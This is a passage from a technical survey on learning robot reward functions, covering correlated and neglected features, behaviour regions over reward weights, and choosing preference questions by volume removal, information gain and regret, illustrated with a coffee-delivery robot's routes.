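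A reward model that relies on a correlated feature instead of the goal itself can still produce good behaviour. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward model on a small grid where an agent had to cover a goal block that appeared in one of two corners. The model gave a reward whenever no goal block was visible, which in that grid happened only when the agent was covering it. In a new grid with goals in both corners, the model's outputs were badly wrong, yet a policy trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. They note that the model would fail if the grid contained an object that removed goal blocks, because it would reward the agent for going to that object.

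### A weight near zero may mean an inattentive teacher

Correlated features leave some weights poorly measured. Inattention can produce a weight that looks well measured and is wrong. The ordinary Boltzmann rule has one rationality coefficient β, which multiplies every weight and cancels from their ratios. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own coefficient for demonstrations:

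P(ξ) ∝ exp(Σ β_l w_l φ_l(ξ)).

Each weight appears only as part of the product β_l w_l, so the demonstrations reveal the products at most, and the ratios no longer escape. The trade-off rate a designer measures is

(β_b b) / (β_a a) = (β_b / β_a) × (b/a).

If a person's true rate is 1.2 m per second, but they attend to people half as reliably as to distance, the designer will measure 0.6 m per second.

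When β_l = 0, the product is zero whatever the true weight is. A teacher who never thinks about the people in the corridor will choose routes by length alone, and the ordinary fit will estimate a penalty near zero for time near people. More trips will narrow the interval around zero, but the designer still can't tell whether the teacher doesn't mind the robot being close to people or hadn't thought about it.

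Merker and colleagues look for neglected features by measuring how much each one varies between demonstrations. A person who is keeping a cup upright will do so every time, so its tilt varies little, but the distance to a laptop the person has forgotten may vary a lot.

1. Simulate demonstrators who care about each possible subset of the features, and record how much each feature varies when they attend to it and when they don't. This shows what counts as a large variance for that feature.
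2. Compute the variance of each feature in the real demonstrations, and find the subset of neglected features that best explains the whole set of variances. A language model first removes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant to the task.
3. Tell the person which features the robot is uncertain about, and ask for new demonstrations that concentrate on them.
4. Fit one weight vector to both sets of demonstrations, with a high β for the features the person presumably attended to in each set and a low β for the rest.

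Indifference and neglect both make a feature vary, so variance alone can't tell them apart, and the method relies on step 3 to do so. The method also treats the variances as independent, but in the first coffee building audible time always has four times the variance of time near people, so new demonstrations there would not help separate the two.

Merker and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated arm carrying coffee. The simulated teacher ignored one or two of the four relevant features in ten initial demonstrations and provided up to five more on request. The method generally recovered the reward faster when it asked about features picked out by the variance test than when it asked about random ones. When the teacher ignored the cup's height above the table, the learned reward was already good at the start. They suggest that trajectories chosen for the other three features may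 happen to do well on height too, in which case the correlation would have hidden the teacher's omission without doing harm.

They then asked 12 people to guide a real arm by hand. Each person gave new demonstrations under three conditions: after no guidance, after watching the arm carry out its current plan, and after hearing which feature the robot was uncertain about. The score was the change in the true reward of the trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest, on a scale where 1 is the whole range of available rewards.

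| Condition | Change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Watching the robot's plan | −0.016 |
| Hearing the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature gives a statistically significant but small advantage, and most of it seems to come from step 4. When Merker and colleagues fitted the demonstrations from the third condition with equal attention to every feature, the change was −0.017. When they applied the attention weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The advantage came largely from knowing what the person had attended to, which the researchers knew only in the condition where they had named a feature. They also always named the right feature, so the study did not test the variance method on people. Participants were told what to care about, so the study did not learn their own preferences.

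The demonstrations also suggest that people can vary a feature widely while attending to it closely, so high variance is not a reliable sign of neglect. When the robot named the distance to the person, that distance varied more between participants (standard deviation 0.099) than it did without guidance (0.022). Merker and colleagues attribute this to participants reading the request in two ways. Some showed a safe working distance, and others moved the arm as far away as they could.

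### Separating the features

The most direct fix is to collect demonstrations where the features don't vary together. If a = 1 and b + 2c = 1.4, route F costs 4.8 − 10c more than route E. A person who usually takes F must have an audible penalty above about 0.48, which rules out (1.4, 0). It doesn't rule out (−0.6, 1.0), so the designer also needs a choice between two routes that are equally long and equally audible but differ in time near people. The two-expert results on identifiability depend on the same kind of variation between environments.

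Such routes may not exist. Nearness and noise could go together in every corridor the designer can use, and the person may have no settled view about an artificial exception. If the features also go together everywhere the robot will work, the split between b and c doesn't affect its behaviour, and the designer needs only b + 2c. But it is hard to know that the link will hold. In the feeding task of Tien and colleagues, the spoon still came mostly from the front even though the training data included policies that acted entirely at random.

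A designer can also ask the person for a reason. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two trajectories and asked which they preferred and which feature was most responsible. They assume that a person names feature f with probability

P(f) = exp(β w_f |Δφ_f|) / Σᵢ exp(β wᵢ |Δφᵢ|),

where Δφ_f is the difference in that feature between the two trajectories. Take a choice between A and B, with β = 1 and the penalties as weights. The table gives the probability of each answer.

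| Penalties (b, c) | "Length" | "Time near people" | "Noise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 0) | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| (0, 0.7) | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| (−0.6, 1.0) | 2% | 0% | 98% |

A single answer of "time near people" makes the first setting about 67 times as plausible relative to the second. Plain choices among the four routes could not separate those two settings, however many were collected. The answer "noise" barely distinguishes the second setting from the third, so the designer would still not know whether the person likes being near the robot.

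Basu and colleagues tested the idea on seven driving features with simulated users, 20 sets of true weights and up to 40 questions. Adding the feature question brought the learned weights closer to the true ones and reduced the reward lost by the resulting driving. In a pilot with a few real users, the fitted β for comparisons was 5.65 with feature questions and 1.6 without them. They think this may be because their algorithm then chose pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare. According to Merker and colleagues, Peng and others (2024) also ask which features make a trajectory preferable. Merker and colleagues' later work aims preference questions at poorly taught features.

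These questions depend on people knowing their own reasons. Someone who has only met robots that were both close and loud may be unable to say which of the two is annoying. Basu and colleagues let people answer "I don't know", which they expect when all the features contribute about equally, and in that case they learn only from the choice. A person may also name the more respectable reason, or the one that is easier to put into words, and that answer would enter the formula as evidence about the weights.

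When neither repair is possible, the designer can at least report what the data determine. For the coffee robot in the first building, the report would give a penalty of 1 per metre and a combined penalty b + 2c of 1.4 with its interval, and note that data from this building can't show how the combined penalty is split between b and c. For nearly tied features, a joint region shows this as a long thin ellipse of plausible pairs (b, c), which separate intervals would hide. Joint regions become unwieldy with many features. The 24 features of the helicopter reward form 276 pairs, and three or more features can be tied without any pair looking nearly tied. A designer can find such combinations by putting the features on comparable scales and using their covariance matrix to look for directions with almost no variance.

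Intervals and joint regions also depend on the choice model being correct. If the learner assumes full attention but the teacher ignored the people in the corridor, the learner will get a small region centred on the wrong value, near b = 0.

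## How far can the weights move before the best behaviour changes?

An interval around a weight matters to the designer only if the robot would behave differently at its two ends. The designer can find by hand where the behaviour changes for the coffee robot's two original features, length and seconds near people. When a = 1, the four routes have penalties of 10 + 6b (A), 12 + 3b (B), 16 + b (C) and 14 + 2.5b (D). B becomes better than A once 3b exceeds 2a, and C becomes better than B once 2b exceeds 4a.

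| Trade-off rate b/a (metres per second) | Best route |
|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | A |
| Between 2/3 and 2 | B |
| Above 2 | C |

At 2/3 and at 2, two routes tie. Route D is never the best.

### Flat boundaries

The same calculation works for any finite set of policies. A policy π is best if no rival earns more, so with weights written as rewards,

w·(μ(π) − μ(π′)) ≥ 0 for every rival π′.

Each competing policy adds one linear inequality. The weight vectors that satisfy it lie on one side of a flat surface through the origin (a line for two weights, a plane for three). The vectors that satisfy all the inequalities make up the policy's behaviour region.

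The weight vectors that make route B best form a cone, because only the direction of a weight vector affects the ranking of policies. The cone is also convex, so if a designer tries two settings and finds that B is best under both, B is also best under every setting on the straight line between them.

For route B, the inequalities are 3b ≥ 2a (from A), 4a ≥ 2b (from C) and 2a ≥ 0.5b (from D). The one from D is redundant, since it only requires b ≤ 4a and C already requires b ≤ 2a. On a graph of b against a, the region is the wedge between the lines b = 2a/3 and b = 2a.

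### A compromise that no weights select

Route D is 14 m long, with 2.5 seconds near people. No value of b/a makes it the best route, even though no other route is better on both features. D scores higher than B only when b/a is above 4, and higher than C only when b/a is below 4/3.

A robot that takes B on half its trips and C on the other half averages 14 m and 2 seconds near people. D is also 14 m long but has half a second more near people. The mixture's reward is the average of B's and C's, so D's reward is always at least 0.5b lower than the higher of the two.

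A plot with length on one axis and seconds on the other shows the same thing. Mixtures of routes can reach any average in the convex hull of the four points, which is a triangle with corners A, B and C. D lies inside it, and a robot that took A on 25% of trips, B on 12.5% and C on 62.5% would match D's features on average. Points with equal cost lie on a straight line. If we slide that line towards lower cost, it last touches the triangle at a corner or along a whole edge, never at an interior point such as D.

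*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states that if the set of achievable outcomes is convex, every policy that no other policy beats on all objectives at once is best under some non-negative weights. The four routes alone are not a convex set, so D can be unbeaten in this sense without being best under any weights. Once the robot may choose at random between routes, the set is convex, and some random mix of routes beats D on all objectives. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) states that, among randomised policies in general, the undominated ones are those that are best under some weights.

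This argument assumes that the person judges the robot by its averages. An office manager might insist that no single trip spend more than 2.5 seconds near people, and otherwise want the shortest route. That manager wants D, and half of the mixture's trips would break the rule. The designer could accommodate this manager by replacing the second feature with "seconds near people beyond 2.5", which is 3.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C and D. D is then best whenever the weights penalise one such second more than 4 m of travel.

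Linear weights can't single out a mixture either. The half-and-half mixture of B and C is best only when b/a is 2, where it ties with B, C and every other mixture of the two. A nonlinear cost can select it. If the cost is the square of the average length plus 14 times the square of the average seconds, B and C each cost 270 and the half-and-half mixture costs 252, the lowest available. Luo and Pappas (2026) prove in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* that a mixture of at most K deterministic policies is enough to minimise any cost function that rises with every objective, where K is the number of objectives.

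### Large changes that do nothing, small ones that switch the route

With a = 1, the designer can nearly triple b, from 0.7 to 1.9, and the robot will still take route B. Raising b further, to 2.1, makes the robot take route C, which is 4 m longer.

The designer could report how far each weight can move from a = b = 1 while the other stays fixed. That gives 0.5 to 1.5 for a, and 2/3 to 2 for b. These ranges hold only if one weight moves at a time. If a falls to 0.6 and b rises to 1.9, both are inside their ranges, but b/a is about 3.2 and the robot takes route C.

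The best route changes abruptly at a boundary, but the lowest cost changes without a jump. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the best achievable reward, plotted against the weights, as a surface of flat pieces that join without gaps. For the coffee robot, the lowest cost rises by 6 for each unit of b while A is best, by 3 while B is best, and by 1 while C is best. These slopes are the number of seconds each route spends near people. Suppose the person's true b is 1.95 and the learned value is 2.05. The robot takes C instead of B, which costs only 0.1 more by the person's own weights. But C also goes through a different part of the building, and the 0.1 leaves out anything there that matters to the person but is missing from the feature list.

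Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, saw both effects in the video game Pac-Man. The game gives 10 points for eating a dot, 200 for eating a ghost, 500 for winning and −500 for losing. They ran inverse reinforcement learning on 100 trajectories from an agent trained on this score. In the learned weights, a ghost was worth about 116 dots instead of 20, and the penalty for losing was about 389 dots instead of 50. They still judged that the learned weights lead to almost the same policies as the true ones.

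They also built an agent that switched between two policies, one that maximised the score and one that avoided eating ghosts. A number λ between 0 and 1 set how much the second goal counted. Up to λ = 0.215 the agent ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. This tipping point resembles a region boundary but isn't a clean example of one, because λ affects how an algorithm learns to switch between two fixed policies.

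### The region of a single policy

Comparing a policy with every rival is easy when there are four routes. In a grid with five ordinary cells and four moves in each, there are already 4⁵ = 1,024 deterministic policies. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid listing them by using Ng and Russell's inequalities. For each state and each alternative action, they require

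w·(μ(s, chosen) − μ(s, other)) ≥ 0,

where μ(s, chosen) is the vector of feature expectations after taking the policy's own action in state s and then following the policy, and μ(s, other) is the same for the alternative. If no single changed action can improve a policy, the policy is optimal, so these inequalities are enough. The small grid needs 15 of them. Brown and Niekum call the resulting set of weights the policy's behavioural equivalence class, and they use linear programming to discard redundant inequalities such as the one from route D.

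In one example, a grid has white cells and one grey cell. The policy's region, meaning the weights for which the policy is optimal, contains those that penalise both colours and penalise grey enough for the agent to go round the grey cell from the top right corner. A demonstration that starts in that corner is enough to determine this region. A demonstration from another cell also fits weights that penalise the two colours equally. The cone of weights that fits a demonstration always contains the policy's region and may be much larger.

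Brown and Niekum state that a robot using any weights in the class does as well as one using the true weights, provided the reward isn't the same in every state. The claim also requires that the weights are not on a boundary. If a person's true weights are a = b = 1 and the learner returns a = 1 and b = 2, route B is still optimal under the learned weights, but C ties with it. If the robot picks C, the person's reward is 2 lower than with B.

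Brown and Niekum wanted to find the smallest set of demonstrations that teaches a policy. Each demonstration establishes some faces of the region of weights for which the policy is optimal, and their algorithm repeatedly picks the one that establishes the most new faces. They compared it with an earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes, which picks demonstrations to shrink the volume of weights that remain possible and estimates that volume by random sampling. On 20 random 9 × 9 grids with eight features, the earlier method, using ten million samples, took nearly three hours and chose 8.5 state-action pairs on average. The learner then chose a wrong action in 18.6% of states. Brown and Niekum's algorithm took about one second and chose 17.2 pairs, and the learner's error rate was 0.7%.

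Ties cause part of the trouble with volume. Someone who sometimes takes B and sometimes C reveals that b = 2a, and the weights that satisfy this equation form a line, which has no area. With three features, such a tie leaves a plane of possible weights, which has no volume. A method that stops at zero volume would stop there, even though the plane may cross several regions.

### Finding all the regions

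A designer needs the full list of regions to know everything the weights could make the robot do. Research on multi-objective reinforcement learning, which treats each feature as a separate objective, has studied the same problem. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines a convex coverage set as a set of policies that contains a best policy for every weight vector. For the coffee robot with positive weights, A, B and C form such a set, and the mixtures of B and C that tie at b/a = 2 can be left out.

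One established method, optimistic linear support, builds the set by looking for the weights where a new policy could help most.

1. Plan with only length counting, which gives A, and with only seconds counting, which gives C.
2. Find where A and C tie, at b/a = 1.2, and plan there. B is cheaper than both at that rate, so it joins the set.
3. Find the new ties, at 2/3 (A and B) and at 2 (B and C), and plan at both. No route is cheaper than the tied ones, so the set is complete.

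That takes five planning runs, but the algorithm in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) needs only one. Li, Ju and Shroff prove that the achievable outcomes of a finite decision process form a polytope, a many-sided shape with flat faces, and that deterministic policies produce all its corners. They also prove that policies at neighbouring corners almost always differ in their action in only one state. Their algorithm finds one corner by ordinary planning, evaluates every policy that differs from it in one state, identifies the neighbouring corners among them, and repeats the process from each. With 8 states and 7 actions, each corner has 48 such policies to check, out of about 5.8 million deterministic policies. Luo and Pappas extend the geometry to problems that measure long-run average cost per step, and apply it to a sensor that trades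 the accuracy of its reports against the energy it uses to send them.

Moving the weights across a boundary between neighbouring regions usually changes one action in one state. The change can still be easy to notice, because that state may be the junction where two routes split.

*Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) calls two policies neighbours if some weight vector makes both of them best. A and B are neighbours, and so are B and C. A and C are not, so no positive weights could explain the person who alternated between A and C.

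The work per region is manageable, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of features. Suppose a robot passes d junctions, and at junction i it can either collect one unit of feature i or collect nothing. Its best choice there depends only on the sign of weight i, so there are 2ᵈ regions. That is 1,024 for ten features and about 16.8 million for 24, the number of features in the helicopter reward. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) uses this construction to show that a complete library may need exponentially many policies, and that randomising doesn't reduce the number. It also shows that someone who only needs to know the robot's first action may need far less than a complete library, because in this construction entering the series of junctions is always a best first move.

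More states have a similar effect. *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2019) studies vehicles in industrial buildings, where a user marks one-way roads, speed limits and areas to avoid. The planner minimises travel time plus a penalty for each broken rule, and an equivalence region is a set of penalties that all give the same path. Because the weight on time is fixed at 1, each region is a slice through a cone, so its faces need not pass through the origin. For the coffee robot, fixing a = 1 turns the three wedges into three intervals of b.

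Wilde and colleagues prove that counting the regions is at least as hard as counting all the paths between two points on a map. If every stretch of road has its own penalty, the user can make any path the best one by setting its penalties to zero and all the others very high. So they draw penalties at random, plan a path for each draw, and use the distinct paths to choose questions for the user.

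Sampling can miss small regions, and Wilde and colleagues found that region sizes vary drastically. Size also depends on units. With length in metres, routes A, B and C are best for 37%, 33% and 30% of the positive directions in weight space. In centimetres, A is best for 99%, and a hundred random directions would miss C about 73% of the time, even though the routes have not changed.

### Continuous choices

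A robot that can adjust its path by any amount may have infinitely many best behaviours as the weights vary. Suppose its straight path down a corridor is 10 m long and puts it near people for 4 seconds. It can swerve by up to 1 m before it reaches a wall, and swerving by x metres adds x² metres to the path and removes 2x seconds near people. It could also use another corridor, which is 15 m long and passes nobody. If the penalty is a = 1 per metre and b per second near people, the best swerve is x = b until the robot reaches the wall at b = 1.

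| b | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Swerve by b metres |
| 1 to 2 | Swerve by 1 m, along the wall |
| Above 2 | Take the other corridor |

Between 0 and 1, every change in b changes the path a little, and a small error in b raises the robot's cost only slightly. If the true b is 0.5 and the designer uses 0.6, the robot's cost is 0.01 higher than it could be. Between 1 and 2, changing b has no effect on the path, and at 2 the robot switches to a path that is 4 m longer.

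*Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) describes the same pattern for a robot planning a path around an obstacle. Many weights lead to the tightest feasible detour on one side, and the planner switches to the other side only when the weight on path length is high enough.

### A different building, a different set of regions

The boundaries at 2/3 and 2 depend on the features of the four available routes. If B closes for repairs, A is best when b/a is below 8/7, C is best when it is above 4/3, and D, which was not best under any weights before, is best in between. With a = b = 1, the robot now takes A.

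Changing how the robot moves has the same kind of effect. Suppose a new speed limit halves the robot's speed near people, doubling the time it spends near them on every route. The boundaries drop to 1/3 and 1. The weights a = b = 1, which used to be well inside B's region, are now on the boundary between B and C.

A designer who expects routes to close needs to know how the weights rank all of them. Each of the six pairs of routes ties at a different value of b/a. These six values divide the positive weights into seven regions with different rankings, but there are only three regions if the designer considers just the best route. The method in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer choose which kind of equivalence matters when learning a reward, such as the same ranking of trajectories or the same predicted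 answers.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora show how much can change when only the goal moves. Their simulated vehicle drives at constant speed along smooth curves, and its reward penalises path length and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The user's true weight on each is 0.5. For each set of weights, the table gives the resulting path's reward under the true weights.

| Weights (length, jerk) | Reward with the first goal | Reward with the second goal |
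|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), true | −5.84 | −3.39 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | −5.92 | −3.56 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | −6.36 | −3.39 |

For the first goal, a designer would prefer the estimate that puts too much weight on jerk, but for the second goal the other estimate is better and performs as well as the true weights to the precision shown.

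## How do preference questions narrow down the weights?

A designer can use a well-chosen preference question to find out which side of a boundary between behaviour regions the person's weights are on, without waiting for a demonstration that happens to reveal it.

### One answer as a cut

If a person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 and makes no mistake, their weights satisfy

w·(φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂)) ≥ 0.

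Each answer to a preference question gives an inequality on the weights. Like the inequalities that bound a behaviour region, it keeps the weights on one side of a flat surface and rules out the rest. For example, a person who chooses route C over route A accepts 6 m of extra travel to save 5 seconds near people, so 5b is at least 6a, and b/a is at least 1.2. The four coffee routes form six pairs, so they allow six questions.

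| Question | Rate b/a at which the routes tie | Choice above that rate | Still open after a demonstration of B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 2/3 | B | No |
| A or D | 8/7 | D | Yes |
| A or C | 1.2 | C | Yes |
| C or D | 4/3 | C | Yes |
| B or C | 2 | C | No |
| B or D | 4 | D | No |

A demonstration of B puts the rate b/a between 2/3 and 2, which already settles three of the questions. Asking the person to choose between B and D would teach the designer nothing, because everyone with a rate below 4 prefers B. If the designer asks about A and C and the person picks C, the range narrows to between 1.2 and 2. The robot still takes B, so the answer doesn't change its route in this building. The answer would matter if B closed, because A would then be best for rates below 8/7, which the answer rules out.

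Without any demonstration, two questions are enough to find anyone's best route among the four. The designer asks the person to choose between A and C, then between the winner and B. Finding the rate takes more questions. After a demonstration of B, the designer would need eight questions, each halving the remaining range, to narrow the rate to a range 0.01 wide, but the four routes allow only three useful questions.

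### Volume removal

People make mistakes, so most methods make weights that conflict with an answer less probable instead of eliminating them. They keep a posterior over weights and multiply each candidate's probability by the probability of the person's answer under that candidate. Suppose two candidates both have a = 1, but one has b = 1 and the other has b = 1.5. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the probability that the person picks C over A is 27% for b = 1 and 82% for b = 1.5. If the person picks C, b = 1.5 becomes 3.0 times as plausible relative to b = 1 as it was before, but b = 1 is not ruled out.

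Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, turned to comparisons because people often can't demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or steer an arm with many joints, and can't say how many points a trajectory deserves. They also noted that the learned reward depends strongly on which environments and trajectories the learner saw in training, so they let the system construct its own questions. Its trajectories obey the physics of the car or robot. Each question maximises the expected volume removed from the space of possible weights:

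score(Q) = E[1 − P(q | Q, w)],

where the average runs over the candidate weights w and the possible answers q. A candidate that gave the actual answer a probability of 0.27 loses 73% of its share, and the score adds up these losses. With hard cuts, the best question would divide the remaining weights in half.

As in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the learner works with a sample of weight vectors from the posterior. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, drew 1,000 of them at each step. To speed up the sampling, they replaced the Boltzmann probability with min(1, exp(w·ψ)), where ψ is the features of the chosen trajectory minus those of the rejected one. Weight vectors that agree with the answer keep their full share, and the others lose more the more strongly they disagree. For example, the answer "C over A" leaves the share of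 b = 1.5 unchanged and multiplies the share of b = 1 by 0.37.

Sadigh and colleagues reported that, in a driving simulation, their method converged on the right reward faster than methods that did not choose or construct their own questions, and they then tried it with people. They also proved a bound on the number of questions. According to Bıyık and Sadigh, if the method asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best possible strategy, it removes at least 1 − ε of the volume that strategy would remove. With about three times as many questions, it removes at least 95% of that volume.

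### Asking ten questions at a time

The person has to wait while the system computes each question. Bıyık and Sadigh shortened the wait by generating ten questions together. They drew 500,000 random pairs of trajectories in advance, scored them all, and picked ten dissimilar pairs from the 200 best. Their most successful selection method, successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and discards the one with the lower score until ten remain.

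| Task | One question at a time (seconds per question) | Batches with successive elimination (seconds per question) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79.2 | 5.5 |
| Lunar lander | 177.4 | 4.1 |
| Mountain car | 96.4 | 3.8 |
| Swimmer | 188.9 | 4.1 |
| Ball tossing | 149.3 | 3.9 |

The comparison somewhat favours the batch methods, since they used the prepared set while the one-at-a-time method searched over continuous trajectories, as Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge. Batches also have a drawback, because the tenth question can't take account of the answers to the other nine. In a simple linear system with noisy simulated answers, the one-at-a-time method learned the most from each question. It did worse than the batches in the lunar lander and ball-tossing tasks, probably because its optimiser got stuck on poor questions. Bıyık and Sadigh suggested that determinantal point processes, probability distributions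 that favour sets of dissimilar items, might produce better batches. They and others pursued the idea in later versions of the work, including a 2024 journal version.

Ten people answered 150 questions about driving and ball tossing. In the driving task, 70 questions were enough for sensible steering, and in the tossing task the weights converged reasonably well after about 100. Most drivers' weights were similar. The posterior stayed wider for two people. One preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses.

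In the tossing task, some people wanted the ball in the green basket. They preferred a long throw that missed to one that landed in the red basket, because the long throw was at least an attempt at the green basket. A designer who saw a positive weight on distance could wrongly conclude that these people liked long throws.

### Questions that people can answer

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found in *Asking Easy Questions* that volume removal can give its highest score to a question whose answer reveals nothing. For any candidate w, the expected value of 1 − P(q | Q, w) over the answers is one minus the sum of the squared answer probabilities. With K options, the score therefore can't exceed 1 − 1/K, which it reaches when all the answers are equally likely. A question that shows the same trajectory K times reaches this maximum. The researchers argue that volume removal had worked in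 practice only because its optimiser usually stopped at a local optimum before finding such a question.

Their remedy is to maximise information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights:

I = H(q | Q) − E[H(q | Q, w)].

H is entropy, measured in bits. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the person's uncertainty, averaged over the candidate weights. A good question has an answer that the learner can't predict and the person can give with confidence. The table gives the scores of four questions for two equally plausible candidates, b = 1 and b = 1.5, with a = 1 and β = 1.

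| Question | Volume-removal score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A or A | 0.50 | 0 |
| A or C | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| B or D | 0.32 | 0.002 |
| A or B | 0.27 | 0.05 |

Volume removal also ranks "B or D" above "A or B", although "A or B" yields more than 25 times as much information. The choice between B and D is uncertain under both candidates, and volume removal favors questions with uncertain answers.

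Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal on all four tasks, in simulations with 100 randomly generated users per task. Learning was measured by weight alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain, especially early on. Adding an "About Equal" button helped too. In that version, a person must perceive a reward difference of δ before choosing an option. With δ = 1, someone facing two equally good options presses the button 46% of the time and picks each option 27% of the time.

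Bıyık and colleagues then tested both methods on people, 15 in the two simulated tasks (driving and tossing) and 12 with a real Fetch robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions, half from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart when answering the information-gain questions, and they preferred the behaviour that the information-gain weights produced. The researchers had first asked everyone to rank the features, to encourage consistent answers. People without that preparation might well have answered less consistently.

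The 2019 paper also claimed that greedy questioning, which picks the best next question without planning ahead, has a guarantee like the one for volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues withdrew this claim in their 2020 paper. The guarantee requires diminishing returns, which information gain may not have when questions depend on earlier answers. Bıyık and colleagues also noted that the volume-removal guarantee isn't very informative about learning either, because it concerns an unnormalised volume.

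Information gain can also determine when the robot stops asking questions. The designer sets a minimum expected gain for each question, and the robot stops when no question exceeds its minimum. Suppose the minimum is 0.1 bits. The robot asks "A or C", and after the answer C, the same question still has an expected gain of 0.18 bits, so the robot asks it again. After a second C, the expected gain falls to 0.09 bits and the robot stops. This arithmetic treats the two answers as independent given the weights. Somebody who hears the same question twice will probably repeat their answer, so the second C is weaker evidence than the formula assumes.

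### Hard cuts and a single mistake

Shi and Knox go back to hard cuts. Their method starts with every weight between 0 and 1. It finds a central point of the region that remains and constructs a question whose cut passes through that point, and the answer removes one side of the cut. The geometry comes from cutting-plane methods in optimisation, which offer two kinds of centre. The analytic centre depends on the distances to the region's faces, and the volumetric centre depends on volume. Using the volumetric centre removes more of the region per question but takes more effort to program.

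The number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where n is the number of features, R is the size of the starting box and ε is the tolerated error. Halving ε therefore adds a fixed number of questions, proportional to n. The bound is based on how much volume each cut removes, but with three or more features a region can have almost no volume and still be long in one direction, which leaves some trade-off rate undetermined.

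Shi and Knox don't model mistaken answers. Suppose the person's true weights are a = b = 1, and they have demonstrated B. Asked to choose between A and C, they say C, which happens 27% of the time under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. The hard cut then deletes every rate below 1.2, including the true rate of 1. Even if the person makes no more mistakes, each later answer pushes the estimate down towards 1.2, but never below it. The robot still takes B, but if B closes it will take D, although the person would prefer A.

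A soft update recovers more easily from the mistake. The wrong answer makes b = 1.5 three times as plausible relative to b = 1, but one correct answer to the same question later shifts the odds back by a factor of four.

Shi and Knox say the benefits of their method include that the constraints never conflict and that it never asks the same question twice. Both follow from how the method picks its questions. Every cut passes through the inside of the region, so some weights survive whichever answer the person gives. Random answers would also produce a conflict-free region, so the absence of conflict is not evidence that the person answered carefully.

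The questions also get harder as the region shrinks, because each new cut passes closer to the person's true weights. A person with a rate of 1.25 picks C over A only 56% of the time at β = 1. Shi and Knox can make a question easier by scaling up the difference between the options. For this person to answer correctly 95% of the time, the designer would have to offer a choice between about 59 seconds less near people and 71 m less travel, which are far larger differences than any on a coffee run.

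Such questions are possible because the options are made-up lists of feature values, with no check that a robot could produce them. In the building where the robot's motor is always audible for twice as long as the robot is near people, no pair of real routes can separate the two features, but a designer can describe a route that does. However, an option may be physically impossible, such as a very short trip with almost no acceleration. Sadigh and colleagues avoided this by requiring every trajectory to obey the dynamics. Shi and Knox suggest rounding the numbers and moving the options closer to familiar ones for people who struggle with unusual hypotheticals. Their paper covers only process and theory, with no simulations or tests with people, so it doesn't show how well people answer such questions.

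### Questions that can't change the robot's behaviour

Information gain counts any reduction in uncertainty about the weights, even if it doesn't change the robot's route. The question "A or C" has an information gain of 0.23 bits because it helps distinguish b = 1 from b = 1.5, although both weights send the robot along B.

Wilde and colleagues, who had mapped the equivalence regions for industrial vehicles, proposed a different rule in 2020, based on maximum regret. It finds the two plausible weight vectors whose best trajectories do worst under each other's weights, and asks the person to choose between those trajectories. If the plausible rates are 0.5, 1 and 2.5, the best routes are A, B and C respectively. Taking A for a person with a rate of 2.5 costs 25 instead of 18.5, and taking C for a person with a rate of 0.5 costs 16.5 instead of 13. No other pair has as much regret, so the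 question is "A or C". If only the rates 1 and 1.5 remain, both lead to B, so the regret is zero and no more questions are needed.

Ellis and colleagues generalised this idea in their 2024 paper on acquisition functions, the scores by which an algorithm ranks possible questions. The designer chooses a measure of how alike two weight vectors are. The rule then picks the question after which two weight vectors drawn from the posterior will, on average, be most alike by that measure. If the measure is whether the weights lead to the same best route, a question scores nothing for distinguishing b = 1 from b = 1.5. If the measure is whether they rank all four routes the same way, "A or C" is useful again, because the first candidate ranks A second and the other ranks it last. Ellis and colleagues reported that their method outperformed information gain on a synthetic task, a task with an assistive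 robot whose setting changed after training, and a language task.

The choice of measure depends on where the robot will work. A designer who treats b = 1 and b = 1.5 as equivalent saves questions, but if B closes, the first candidate sends the robot along A and the second along C. Wilde and colleagues' rule has the same limitation if it considers only the current building.

### Starting from a demonstration

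The answer to a two-option question gives at most 1 bit of information, and a demonstration usually gives more. But people are often poor demonstrators, and Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes a learner that forms a rough prior from demonstrations and then refines it with questions.

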